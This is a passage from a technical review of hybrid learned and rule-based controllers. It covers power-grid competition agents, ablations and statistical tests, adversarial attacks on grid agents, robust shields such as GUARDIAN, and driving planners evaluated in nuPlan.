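| Learned agent with both improvements | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The improvements raised the rules' score by 27%, and two thirds of that gain came with the simple return to the original layout. The learned agent led by only 0.22 points, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.85). A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the standard deviations, runs from about −2.0 to +2.5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for this learned agent but not a small one.

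The learned agent also relied on rules for quiet periods, reconnection and returning to the original layout, and it simulated actions before executing them, so the comparison measures what learning adds to these rules, not what a policy can do alone. Lehna and colleagues still favour learning for larger grids because the learned agent decided faster. Its neural network ranks all 508 actions at once, so the agent usually finds a suitable one after fewer simulations.

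A learned controller's speed matters little if the slower method is fast enough. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) compare learned and search-based controllers in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*. On a grid with 36 substations, a program that simulated every possible action earned about 6% more reward than their learned controller. The program took 184 milliseconds per step on average and the learned controller took less than one, but both times are negligible when the grid allows five minutes.

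They also tested a larger grid with an opponent, where a complete run lasts 2,017 steps. An ordinary learned policy survived 113 steps on average. Their controller, with an added network that predicts how heavily each action will load the lines, survived 435. LJN, a specialised controller that engineers developed from a winning 2023 entry, survived 718 without changing generation. The test covered only five weeks, and none of the three came close to surviving a full week on average.

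### The AlphaZero study

AlphaZero is a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, applied the method to a grid with 14 substations. When a line's loading exceeds 0.98, the program simulates up to 250 sequences of switching actions. It decides which action to explore next by choosing the one with the highest value of

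Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average reward after action a in the simulations so far, P is the probability the network gives to the action, and c is a constant. N is the number of times the program has explored state s, and n is the number of times it has tried action a there. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. An action with Q = 0.8 and P = 0.5 that the program has tried 60 times scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.88. Another with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.3 that it has tried only 4 times scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 10/5 = 1.2. The program therefore explores the second action next, although its results so far are worse. After the search, the network learns to imitate the action that kept the grid running longest.

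In this test, a full run lasts four weeks. When the controller did nothing, the grid survived for 10.5% of the run on average. It survived for 40.3% with a standard learned policy that switched lines and substations, 91.8% with a stronger learned policy and supporting rules, and 98.4% with the best AlphaZero version. These figures are the best results reached during training (averaged over four training runs for the last two methods), so they are somewhat optimistic.

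Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and that a reliable controller also needs a few rules from grid engineering. Their AlphaZero controller has three: it acts only above the loading threshold, reconnects lines automatically and returns to the original layout in safe conditions. The conclusion is plausible, but they didn't test the controller without these rules. The increase from 40.3% to 91.8% can't be credited to the rules alone, because the learning algorithm was also better and the reward was different.

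In their experiments, a version that ignored the network's suggestions during the search survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps, almost as many as the 7,250 for the version that used them, and it needed less training. Hand-written detail in the reward didn't necessarily help either. A reward of 1 for every step survived worked better than more elaborate formulas, including one that combined four engineering goals, with which the agent survived only 4,484 steps.

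### A controller without a learned policy

In November 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues published a controller for the AI4REALNET competition that uses no learned policy. If the highest loading is at most 0.90, the controller mostly undoes earlier emergency measures, for example by returning power stations to their cheapest output. Above 0.90, it starts by changing generation, and it begins a wider search if the forecast loading without any action is 1.30 or more.

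The search draws on a library of 907 substation layouts that relieved overloads in earlier simulations. It also considers opening lines, changing generation, using batteries and curtailment, which means reducing the output of wind and solar plants. To find lines worth opening, it uses a standard approximation for the power on line ℓ after line e is removed:

new flow on ℓ = old flow on ℓ + L · (old flow on e).

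The factor L depends on the layout of the grid. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, L is 1.

The controller then simulates each candidate action for two steps with the full power-flow equations and scores the result. Each line below its limit adds −(1 − ρ)² to the score, and each overloaded line adds 200(ρ − 1)², multiplied by up to four as the line nears automatic disconnection. A line at 90% of its limit (ρ = 0.9) lowers the score by 0.01, while a line at 110% raises it by between 2 and 8. The controller also adds small penalties for curtailment and, in quiet conditions, for redispatch. It chooses the action with the lowest score and tries to combine it with good actions in other regions.

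On the team's own computers, the complete controller finished 706 of 764 one-week scenarios (92.4%), while a controller that took no action finished 152. In the competition's final test, the complete controller finished 189 of 208 hidden scenarios (90.9%). Its completion rate fell only slightly, so it had not just adapted to the scenarios its designers had used. But all these scenarios use the same grid and the same kind of opponent.

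The researchers also switched off one component at a time (an ablation) and repeated the 764 scenarios with the same random seeds. "Lost" counts the scenarios the controller completed only with the component, and "gained" counts those it completed only without it. A small p means such an uneven split would be unlikely if the component had no effect.

| Component switched off | Completed | Lost | Gained | p |
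|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 706 | – | – | – |
| The team's program for adjusting generation | 682 | 43 | 19 | 0.003 |
| OptimCVXPY, RTE's published program for the same purpose | 631 | 89 | 14 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Adjusting generation ahead of planned outages | 700 | 11 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Extra substation layouts generated during operation | 689 | 42 | 25 | 0.050 |
| Opening lines to relieve overloads | 702 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
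| Keeping chosen lines disconnected | 679 | 60 | 33 | 0.007 |
| Preparing the layout for planned outages | 689 | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Keeping power stations able to reduce output | 697 | 34 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Longer simulation during overloads | 688 | 34 | 16 | 0.015 |

OptimCVXPY shows why an engineer should test a component both alone and as part of the whole. On its own, it completed 70 scenarios, fewer than doing nothing. In 485 of its failures, its commands required changes that power stations could not deliver. Yet removing it from the complete controller reduced the number of completed scenarios by 75, a larger drop than from removing any other component. The complete controller first checks OptimCVXPY's proposals in a simulation, which filters out many of the harmful ones and keeps the useful ones.

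Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried three ways of adding learning to earlier versions of the controller. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score. The best learned estimate of an action's long-term value only matched the hand-written cost formula. A policy that chose actions directly, without comparing them in simulation, did worse after training than before.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive a fault 40 to 200 steps later. When one action led to survival and another to failure, the classifiers ranked the better one higher only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning would have been most useful at this range, because the controller's own simulations look only a few steps ahead. The researchers stress that these results apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

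Simulation was also fast enough for this grid. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. According to the paper's analysis, computing time grows with the number of nodes to the power of 1.5. With the same number of candidates, a decision that takes 0.77 seconds on this grid would take about three and a half minutes on one with 5,000 nodes. A learned policy that shortens the list of candidates could be much more useful on a grid that size, although running the simulations in parallel would also help.

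### Preventing attacks by keeping lines disconnected

One rule has the controller disconnect an attackable line in each region, because the opponent can't start an attack in a region where such a line is already out of service. The designers chose three lines whose loss raises the loading elsewhere the least and doesn't split the grid. The controller opens them when the forecast loading is at most 0.95. It doesn't simulate this action first, so it can open a line when doing so is dangerous.

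The opponent carried out 62 attacks in the 764 scenarios with the rule and 2,378 without it. The controller still completed 679 scenarios without the rule, compared with 706 with it, so it evidently coped with most of the additional attacks.

Even in the run without the rule, the controller did not face the opponent's full schedule of attacks. Attacks are due about every 32 hours in each of the three regions, or about 16 per week in total, but this run had only about three per week. This is probably because the researchers switched off only the part of the rule that opens lines. The controller still avoided reconnecting a line if it was the only attackable one out of service in its region, so the line disconnected by the first attack could prevent further attacks there. The ablation doesn't include a run with both parts switched off, so it doesn't show how well the controller would handle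 frequent attacks.

On a real grid, a storm can still hit a region where one line is already out. Disconnecting a line in advance would usually leave the grid less able to withstand the next fault, contrary to the purpose of the N-1 standard. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could target another line might exploit the lost reserve. The 27 additional completions are a gain on the benchmark, but they are not evidence that the grid is more robust.

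### Testing the rule on paired scenarios

To find out whether those 27 completions could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares two controllers on the same scenarios. The 764 pairs of runs divide as follows:

| | Completed without the rule | Failed without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with the rule | 646 | 60 |
| Failed with the rule | 33 | 25 |

The 671 scenarios in which both versions completed the week or both failed don't help to decide which is better. The test uses only the other 93. If the rule had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected split would be 46.5 to 46.5, and the actual one was 60 to 33. The probability of 33 or fewer heads in 93 tosses is

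P(X ≤ 33) = Σ C(93, k) / 2⁹³ ≈ 0.0035,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 33 and C(93, k) is the number of ways to get k heads. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.007. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, 706 and 679, would give about 0.018.

Switching off the preparation for planned outages and switching off the extra substation layouts each reduced completions by 17, but the evidence is stronger for the first effect. Without outage preparation, 23 scenarios went from completed to failed and 6 went the other way (p = 0.002). Without the extra layouts, the counts were 42 and 25 (p = 0.050). When so many scenarios change in both directions, a net loss of 17 could much more easily be due to chance.

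The table contains nine such tests, which makes at least one small p more likely to occur by chance than in a single test. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0056. Only the two programs for adjusting generation and the preparation for planned outages meet this limit. The rule for keeping lines disconnected just misses it, but attacks dropped so much that a real effect on this benchmark is still plausible.

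The choice of lines was much less certain than the effect of the rule. During the competition, the controller had an hour to compare its three lines with an alternative set on ten training scenarios. It switched to the alternative if the average improvement exceeded 1.96·s/√10, where s is the standard deviation of the ten differences in score. In the validation phase, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher, so the controller switched. But on the 208 validation scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which is within the noise. When the controller repeated the comparison in the final phase, the alternative scored 4.2 points lower, so the controller kept the original lines.

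Ten scenarios were too few for this decision. The factor 1.96 is also too lenient for such a small sample, where the usual t-test would use 2.26. A controller that retunes its own rules in this way can easily adjust to chance differences between weeks.

The submitted controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase and 189 in the final phase, yet its competition score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. The score also depends on operating costs and renewable energy use, and the researchers have not found the cause of the drop. They had used 33 evaluations on the validation scenarios to decide which components to keep, so the validation score was probably somewhat inflated. An engineer who cares mainly about blackouts would do better to look at completed scenarios separately from the score.

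### What a test without failures can show

Sometimes a controller completes every scenario. PowRL and Baidu's agent did so on all ten three-day scenarios in the set without an opponent. That doesn't mean their failure rate is zero. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

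(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is approximately e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. For ten trials, the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, so even after succeeding in all ten, PowRL could fail in about a quarter of such scenarios.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
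| 24 | 12% |
| 208 | 1.4% |
| 764 | 0.4% |

Once a failure occurs, the 3/n formula no longer applies, and the engineer needs an ordinary confidence interval. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller failed 19 of its 208 final tests, so its failure rate is probably between 6% and 14% per week. At the observed rate of 9%, a real grid as demanding as the benchmark would have nearly five blackouts a year.

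The available scenarios are too few to measure the failure rate of a much better controller. The 2023 competition supplied 832 one-week scenarios, and completing all of them would only show a failure rate below about 0.36% per week, or one blackout every five years. Showing a rate below one in ten years would take about 1,560 independent weeks without a failure. Rerunning the same weeks with different attacks gives more trials, but they share the same weather and demand, so they are not independent and the true bound is higher than 3/n.

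## Testing the combination under attack

An attacker can choose the fault that harms the controller most, whereas ordinary faults occur regardless of what the controller is about to do. Engineers who test against attacks begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can observe, change and know. The worst case is the most harmful outcome of any attack that the threat model allows.

Most tests of hybrid controllers fit one of three threat models. In the first, the attacker disturbs the plant (the physical system under control), for example by disconnecting a power line or pushing a robot. In the second, the attacker changes what the sensors report but leaves the plant alone. In the third, the attacker anticipates the rules, using knowledge of the controller's thresholds and fallbacks to choose when or where to attack, sometimes with only ordinary objects.

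Whether an expert rule helps during an attack depends on whether it overrides the learned policy when the two conflict, whether it uses the same sensors as the policy, and whether its assumptions still hold.

| Attacker | Rule with the last word | Sensors shared with the policy | Assumption most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the plant | Protects if the disturbance stays within the designers' bounds | Little harm, since the sensors still report the true state | Correct model, bounded disturbances |
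| Corrupts observations | Protects only if it allows for false readings or has better information | One false reading can mislead both | Accurate state |
| Anticipates the rules | May itself be the weakness | Little harm, unless the attacker also corrupts them | Faults that don't depend on the controller |

The safe-set argument covers every disturbance within its bounds, including those an attacker who has read the controller's code would choose. A heuristic offers no such protection, because its good record comes from random faults. Suppose a grid's highest loading is just below an activation gate's threshold 2% of the time, and losing a line then would be disastrous. A random fault has a 2% chance of striking at such a moment, but an attacker who knows the threshold can wait for one.

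### Learned attackers against competition winners

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues trained a program to attack three successful agents from the 2020 grid competitions. The program could disconnect a line at most once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could target only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

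The descriptions by van der Sar and colleagues show that all three agents contained expert rules. The KAIST agent won the first 2020 competition, and the Nanyang agent came third. Baidu's PARL agent won the second competition. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

| Agent | Expert rules | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attacker |
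|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Activation gate, automatic reconnection of lines | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL | Activation gate, return to the original layout, simulation of the policy's best actions | 864 | 104 | 7 |
| Nanyang | Activation gate, second policy if the first one's proposal does badly in simulation | 451 | not tested | 98 |

Pan and colleagues report that the attacks reduced the winning agents' performance by more than 90%. Most runs ended after a single attack. Random attacks alone caused most of the damage to the KAIST agent, perhaps because its competition included no attacks. The PARL agent's competition did include random attacks, and that agent lasted 15 times longer against them than against the learned attacker.

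*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes how the PARL agent uses simulation to guarantee that its actions meet the constraints. But the simulation can't predict which line the attacker will disconnect next, so an action can pass the check and still leave the grid in a state where losing one more line would cause a blackout. Lehna and colleagues address this weakness by adding a failure search to their rules, but they tested it against random attacks, not a learned attacker.

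Pan and colleagues didn't test the agents with their rules removed, so the results don't show whether the rules delayed the blackouts or hastened them. They also didn't run the same attacks against a controller that does nothing.

Keeping an agent's code secret would give little protection, because an attacker can practise on a different agent. The Nanyang agent lasted 98 steps, the figure in the table, against an attacker that had practised on the KAIST agent. It lasted longer, 186 steps, against an attacker that had practised on the Nanyang agent itself.

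Even the competition's own opponent can change which controller looks best. Omnes and colleagues ran several agents with and without it. The agent that scored highest without attacks fell from 73.73 to 45.00 with them. Baidu's agent fell much less, from 71.21 to 61.05. An agent from the earlier competition fell from 58.21 to 19.10.

Omnes and colleagues point out that an agent that can withstand the best possible attacker can withstand any other. They deliberately used a weaker opponent because they wanted its attacks to be realistic and hard to predict.

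They also measured how well each agent prepares for attacks. At every step, they simulated an outage of each of the ten attackable lines and checked for overloads. Their score gives 95% of the weight to the worst 20% of the outages. If one of the ten outages would cause an overload, the score is about 22% of its maximum. A simple average would give 90%, and a strict worst-case measure would give zero.

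Baidu's agent was clearly the best prepared. Huawei's agent had done well in the competition but was mostly no better prepared than a controller that only reconnects lines, so it probably survived by responding well after each attack.

### Training against an attacker

Pan and colleagues then kept training the KAIST agent while an attacker disconnected lines. The table again shows the average number of steps before a blackout.

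| Attacks during training | Tested without attacks | Tested with random attacks | Tested with the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker made the agent last about seven times longer under attack, but it still averaged 28 hours before a blackout. It completed every attack-free run. Training against random attacks left the agent slightly worse against the learned attacker, so practice with simple faults doesn't necessarily prepare a controller for deliberate attacks.

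The learned attacker in these tests was the one used in training. Pan and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the improved agent, and a new one might have found other weaknesses. But the agent also did much better against random attacks, so the improvement isn't limited to the attacker from training.

Consistent results across training runs are weaker evidence of robustness, because agents that perform similarly can all share the same weakness. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that grid agents trained with an opponent earned less reward but varied less across five training runs, and interprets the lower variation as a sign of robustness.

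### A learned shield, attacked twice

In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), Xiong, Zhu and colleagues tried to protect finished policies without retraining them. The attacker could shift the system's state slightly at any point in a run, as a bump in the ground or mild turbulence might. A search program looked for shifts that later led to a violation, such as a robot falling over. The researchers used these failures to train a detector that recognises dangerous states and a fallback that takes over when the detector flags one and tries to recover. Because both parts are learned, the study tests the switching arrangement and not hand-written rules.

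They tested 20 controllers, most of them for simulated robots, and measured the shield's protection in two ways. First, they ran the search on the original policy and counted how many of the resulting failures the shield prevented. Then they ran the search again on the shielded controller and compared the number of unsafe states the two searches found. The table shows five of the controllers.

| Controller | Failures of the original policy that the shield prevented | Reduction in unsafe states when the search targeted the combination |
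|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.93% |
| One-legged hopping robot (trained with PPO) | 97.8% | 27.97% |
| Four-legged Ant robot (trained with DDPG) | 94.3% | 93.57% |
| F-16 | 96.4% | 96.69% |
| Helicopter | 100% | 100% |

On every benchmark, the search found at least 22.93% fewer unsafe states for the combination than for the original policy, with the smallest reduction on the humanoid. The humanoid's shield stopped about 92% of the attacks on the original policy, but a new search on the combination still found 77% as many unsafe states as before. A test that only replayed the old attacks would not have shown how many unsafe states remained. The shield changed the average return by about 6%.

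Xiong and colleagues state that their method gives no verifiable guarantee of safety. No fallback can rescue a robot that is already certain to fall, and the detector has learned only from the attacks that the search found. Some later methods do give guarantees, but they require stronger assumptions. Two from 2026 deal with an uncertain plant and corrupted perception.

### Robust shields for an uncertain plant

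The probability shields described earlier can let risk build up, because the policy may take another permitted risk at every step. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a violation budget. At the start, the budget y is the highest probability of a violation that the engineer accepts for the whole run. For each action, the shield assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. It permits the action only if

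Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y

for every set of transition probabilities P in a stated uncertainty set. Each v(s′) must be at least as large as the lowest risk that any policy can guarantee from s′. The condition applies to the average when the policy chooses among actions at random.

Suppose the risk budget is 0.05, and an action leads either to a safe state or to a risky one where even the best policy has a 20% chance of a violation. In 20 trials, the action led to the risky state twice, which gives an estimated probability of 0.1. A shield that relies on this estimate calculates a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and permits the action. But the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. At the upper end the risk is 0.063, so a robust shield forbids the action. If the action had led to the risky state in 20 of 200 trials, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.15. The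 highest risk would then be 0.03, and the robust shield would permit the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the initial budget for all the transitions in the set. Under further conditions, the best policy that obeys an exactly computed shield performs as well as the best policy that is safe for the whole set.

The guarantee holds only if there are finitely many safety-relevant states and the shield observes them correctly. The true transition probabilities must also lie in the uncertainty set. If the set is estimated from data, this holds only with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. The engineer needs samples of every action in every state, and must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition.

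The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could build them. On one Pacman task, small samples left too much uncertainty for any shield to meet the requirement. Shields that relied on point estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a low failure rate, so the proof is the main evidence for the robust shields.

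An uncertainty set estimated from normal operation accounts for sampling error but not for sabotage. If an attacker weakens a car's brakes, the true transitions may fall outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. To cover such an attack, the engineer has to decide how much an attacker could change the transitions, then enlarge the set to match, which makes the shield stricter.

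### GUARDIAN and the problem of shared sensors

A correct filter that makes the final decision can still approve a dangerous action if its sensor readings are false. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 36.0 metres to accelerate safely for one more step, and 33.3 metres if it brakes immediately. Suppose the true gap is 35 metres and an attacker makes the camera report 60. The policy accelerates, and a filter that uses the same camera allows it. A filter with its own radar would measure 35 metres and brake in time, unless the attacker could falsify the radar reading too.

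For systems without a second sensor, Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, make the filter allow for every state that an attacker might be hiding. They assume that the attacker can change each observed value by at most a fixed amount. At every step, a verification program calculates the range of estimates that the perception network could have produced from the uncorrupted observation. The filter then widens this range by the network's normal error to get a set that must contain the true state.

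Let V be a function that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter passes an action u only if

V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every state s in X and every allowed disturbance d,

where f gives the next state. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest value of V in the worst case. If the car's possible gaps run from 35 to 39 metres, the filter rejects the acceleration, even if the single best estimate is 37 metres.

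The set X may include states that no action can make safe. If the possible gaps run from 32 to 42 metres, braking can't prevent a collision from 32 metres. Full braking is still right, because it keeps the car safe whenever any action could. The proof requires that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control is safe for all the states in X. If a corrupted picture left it unclear whether an aircraft was near the left or the right edge of a runway, no single turn would be safe in both cases, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

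The proof also requires that the model is correct, that disturbances are bounded, that the true starting state is inside the safe set, and that there is only one control input (or several that engineers can treat separately). The program must check while running that the set X is small enough.

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimated its position from small runway images, and an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without a filter, but GUARDIAN kept it within the limit of 10 metres from the centre line. At one point the set of possible positions extended beyond the edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the observations, and all stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds,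 well within the 0.1 seconds between decisions.

Another test shows the shared-sensor failure directly. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from its measured distances to four landmarks, and an attacker could falsify each measurement slightly. A standard filter that relied on the estimated position didn't always keep the vehicle inside its permitted area. GUARDIAN kept it inside in all the runs shown, 20 for each of two landmark layouts. The attack was more effective when most landmarks lay along one diagonal, because the distances then gave less information about the vehicle's position in the perpendicular direction. GUARDIAN detected the greater uncertainty and kept the vehicle further from the boundary.

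Computing the safe set is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. A grid with 100 points per variable needs a million points for three state variables and a trillion for six. GUARDIAN's proof assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, so it does not apply to larger changes or a covered camera.

### Provoking a needless fallback

An attacker can also do harm without violating any safety constraint, by making the controller switch to its fallback when there is no danger. A cautious takeover rule makes this easier. One of the delivery robots described earlier kept its fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover, so anyone who could trigger a takeover every 12.45 seconds could permanently prevent the learned policy from regaining control.

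In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for excessive caution in three hand-written planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for automated driving. The attacker could add only ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car, and could not block the road. The researchers found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

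In case studies, boxes or bicycles completely off the road made a car stop permanently on an empty road or before an empty intersection. Another car gave up a necessary lane change merely because a vehicle was following it. The attacker didn't have to tamper with the software or the sensors.

Similar behaviour happens without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Remote help made the problem worse, the trip was more than ten minutes late, and other drivers had to use the oncoming lane. The researchers suspect the planner was at fault, since the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, but they couldn't confirm it. Needless stops can also be dangerous, for instance on a motorway exit ramp.

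*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that exploit a robot's behaviour in a game. Two simulated four-legged robots each try to reach the far end of a field, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The safety filter was itself learned by training against a program that tried to make the robot fail.

Adding the filter to policies after training increased the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7 points. These policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's frequent corrections hampered their play. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, the filter reduced one policy's win rate from 68% to 46% without making it safer.

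A policy trained with the filter did much better, winning 76.5% of its games and avoiding violations in 90%. Its strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other policies. Wu and colleagues prove that training with perfect filters can produce policies that no safe opponent can exploit. The theorem doesn't cover their robot, because its filter allowed violations in 10% of games.

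### Why a failed search does not establish the worst case

A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad. An unsuccessful search shows only that one program, with a certain amount of computing time, found nothing worse. To bound the worst case from above, engineers need a proof or a complete check of every allowed attack:

worst harm found by a search ≤ true worst case ≤ harm allowed by a valid proof.

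Pan and colleagues' results show that testing against a weak attacker can be misleading. The KAIST agent lasted 444 steps against an attacker trained on a weaker agent, but only 18 against one trained on the KAIST agent itself. However, the Nanyang agent's results show that training on the target doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. In Wu and colleagues' game, the opponents came from a fixed pool and none had trained specifically against the finished robot, so its true weakness may be greater than the 11 points measured.

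Even a large number of random trials can miss failures that an attacker could cause. Xiong and colleagues started the helicopter from 40,000 random states and found a failure rate that rounds to 0.00%, while their search found failures in 0.26% of its simulations. If none of the random trials had failed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.0075% on the failure rate. That bound would be correct for random disturbances, but it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses them.

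A complete check is possible for small sets of attacks. If an attacker can disconnect one of ten lines once in a week of 2,016 steps, there are 20,160 possible attacks on each scenario, and engineers can simulate them all. With one attack per day, the number rises to about 10²⁴, which is too many to simulate. Even a complete check covers only the simulated weeks and the stated attacks.

### A test with fixed, adaptive and rule-aware attackers

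An engineer can learn more from three attackers with the same physical limits but different knowledge than from a single one.

| Attacker | What it knows | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing about this controller; follows a set programme or random schedule | Ordinary faults, and changes between versions of the controller |
| Adaptive | The results of its earlier attacks on the complete hybrid | Weaknesses that nobody anticipated |
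| Rule-aware | The thresholds, the fallbacks, their order and their minimum times | Dependence on predictable rules |

A test that uses only a fixed attacker is weak. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) tests a controller that switches between two learned policies at a loading threshold. The paper uses one fixed attacker and compares the controller only with taking no action. The controller survived far longer, but the test doesn't show whether switching helped or whether an attacker could exploit the threshold.

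A fuller test could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what the attacker can change, by how much and how often. Include the sensors that the rules use.
2. Run the hybrid, the policy alone, the rules alone and a controller that does nothing on the same scenarios, with and without the fixed attacker.
3. Train several adaptive attackers against the complete hybrid, from different random seeds, and add attackers that practised on other controllers. Do the same for the policy alone and the rules alone.
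4. Give the rule-aware attacker two separate goals, to cause a violation and to keep the fallback in control without one.
5. Report the worst result as well as the average, along with the intervention rate, the time spent in the fallback and the effort that went into the search. If doubling the effort still makes the result worse, the search was too short.
6. After any change to the policy or the rules, train the adaptive attackers again. Replaying the old attacks is useful for finding old faults but not new ones.

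The rule-aware attacker should also be free to ignore conventions that exist only in the benchmark, such as the one that lets a grid controller block attacks by keeping a line disconnected.

Suppose the hybrid survives 95% of runs against the fixed attacker and 40% against the rule-aware one, while the policy alone survives 80% and 60%. The rules then help with ordinary faults but lower the worst survival rate found from 60% to 40%. The engineer could remove one rule at a time to find the cause, but would have to retrain the attackers for each version, because an attack that depends on a rule may fail once that rule is gone even if the system is no safer.

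## Testing outside the scenarios used for tuning: automated driving

A rule can fail in new conditions even when nobody is attacking it. Engineers choose its thresholds, candidate manoeuvres and scoring weights by comparing alternatives on scenarios they already have, and their choices may suit those scenarios better than any others. A hand-written rule with a few adjustable numbers can overfit in this way, although people usually associate overfitting with neural networks.

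One cause is luck. Suppose an engineer compares ten equally good thresholds, and chance shifts each test score by about 2 points. On average, the top scorer will land about 3 points above its true level, and this advantage disappears on fresh scenarios. The power-grid controller that used only ten trial scenarios to choose which lines to keep disconnected lost nearly all its expected gain this way.

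Testing on more scenarios reduces the effect of luck, but it can't show how a rule performs outside the conditions that all the scenarios share. Suppose a rule lets a car merge when the next car in the other lane is at least 10 metres behind, and an engineer chose this distance in a simulator where drivers always brake for a merging car. Simulating more merges there won't test the rule against a driver who speeds up. In automated driving, several groups have tested the same planners (the software that chooses a car's path and speed) with different simulated drivers.

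### nuPlan and PDM-Closed

Much of this work uses nuPlan, a simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. Each scenario starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds, during which the planner controls one car. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements, whatever the planner does, or follow a rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The rule sets a vehicle's acceleration to

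dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s* the gap it tries to keep. The constants a and δ determine how strongly it accelerates.

This example uses a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and a desired gap, s*, of 1 metre plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. When the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 10 m/s, s* is 16 metres. If the actual gap is 32 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 16 metres it brakes gently, at 0.20 m/s², and at 10 metres it brakes at 1.76 m/s². The rule keeps the car a sensible distance from the vehicle ahead in its lane, but it does not account for vehicles in the neighbouring lane, even when the two lanes are about to merge.

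*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces PDM-Closed, a planner built from the same rule. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions, at the centre of the lane and 1 metre to either side. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity, and selects the highest-scoring one. If even that candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

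On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in IDM traffic. The IDM rule alone scored 77, and the best existing learned planner in the comparison scored 72. The recorded human drive scored 94 when the other vehicles also replayed their recordings, but only 80 in IDM traffic, so PDM-Closed's score of 92 doesn't mean it drives better than a person.

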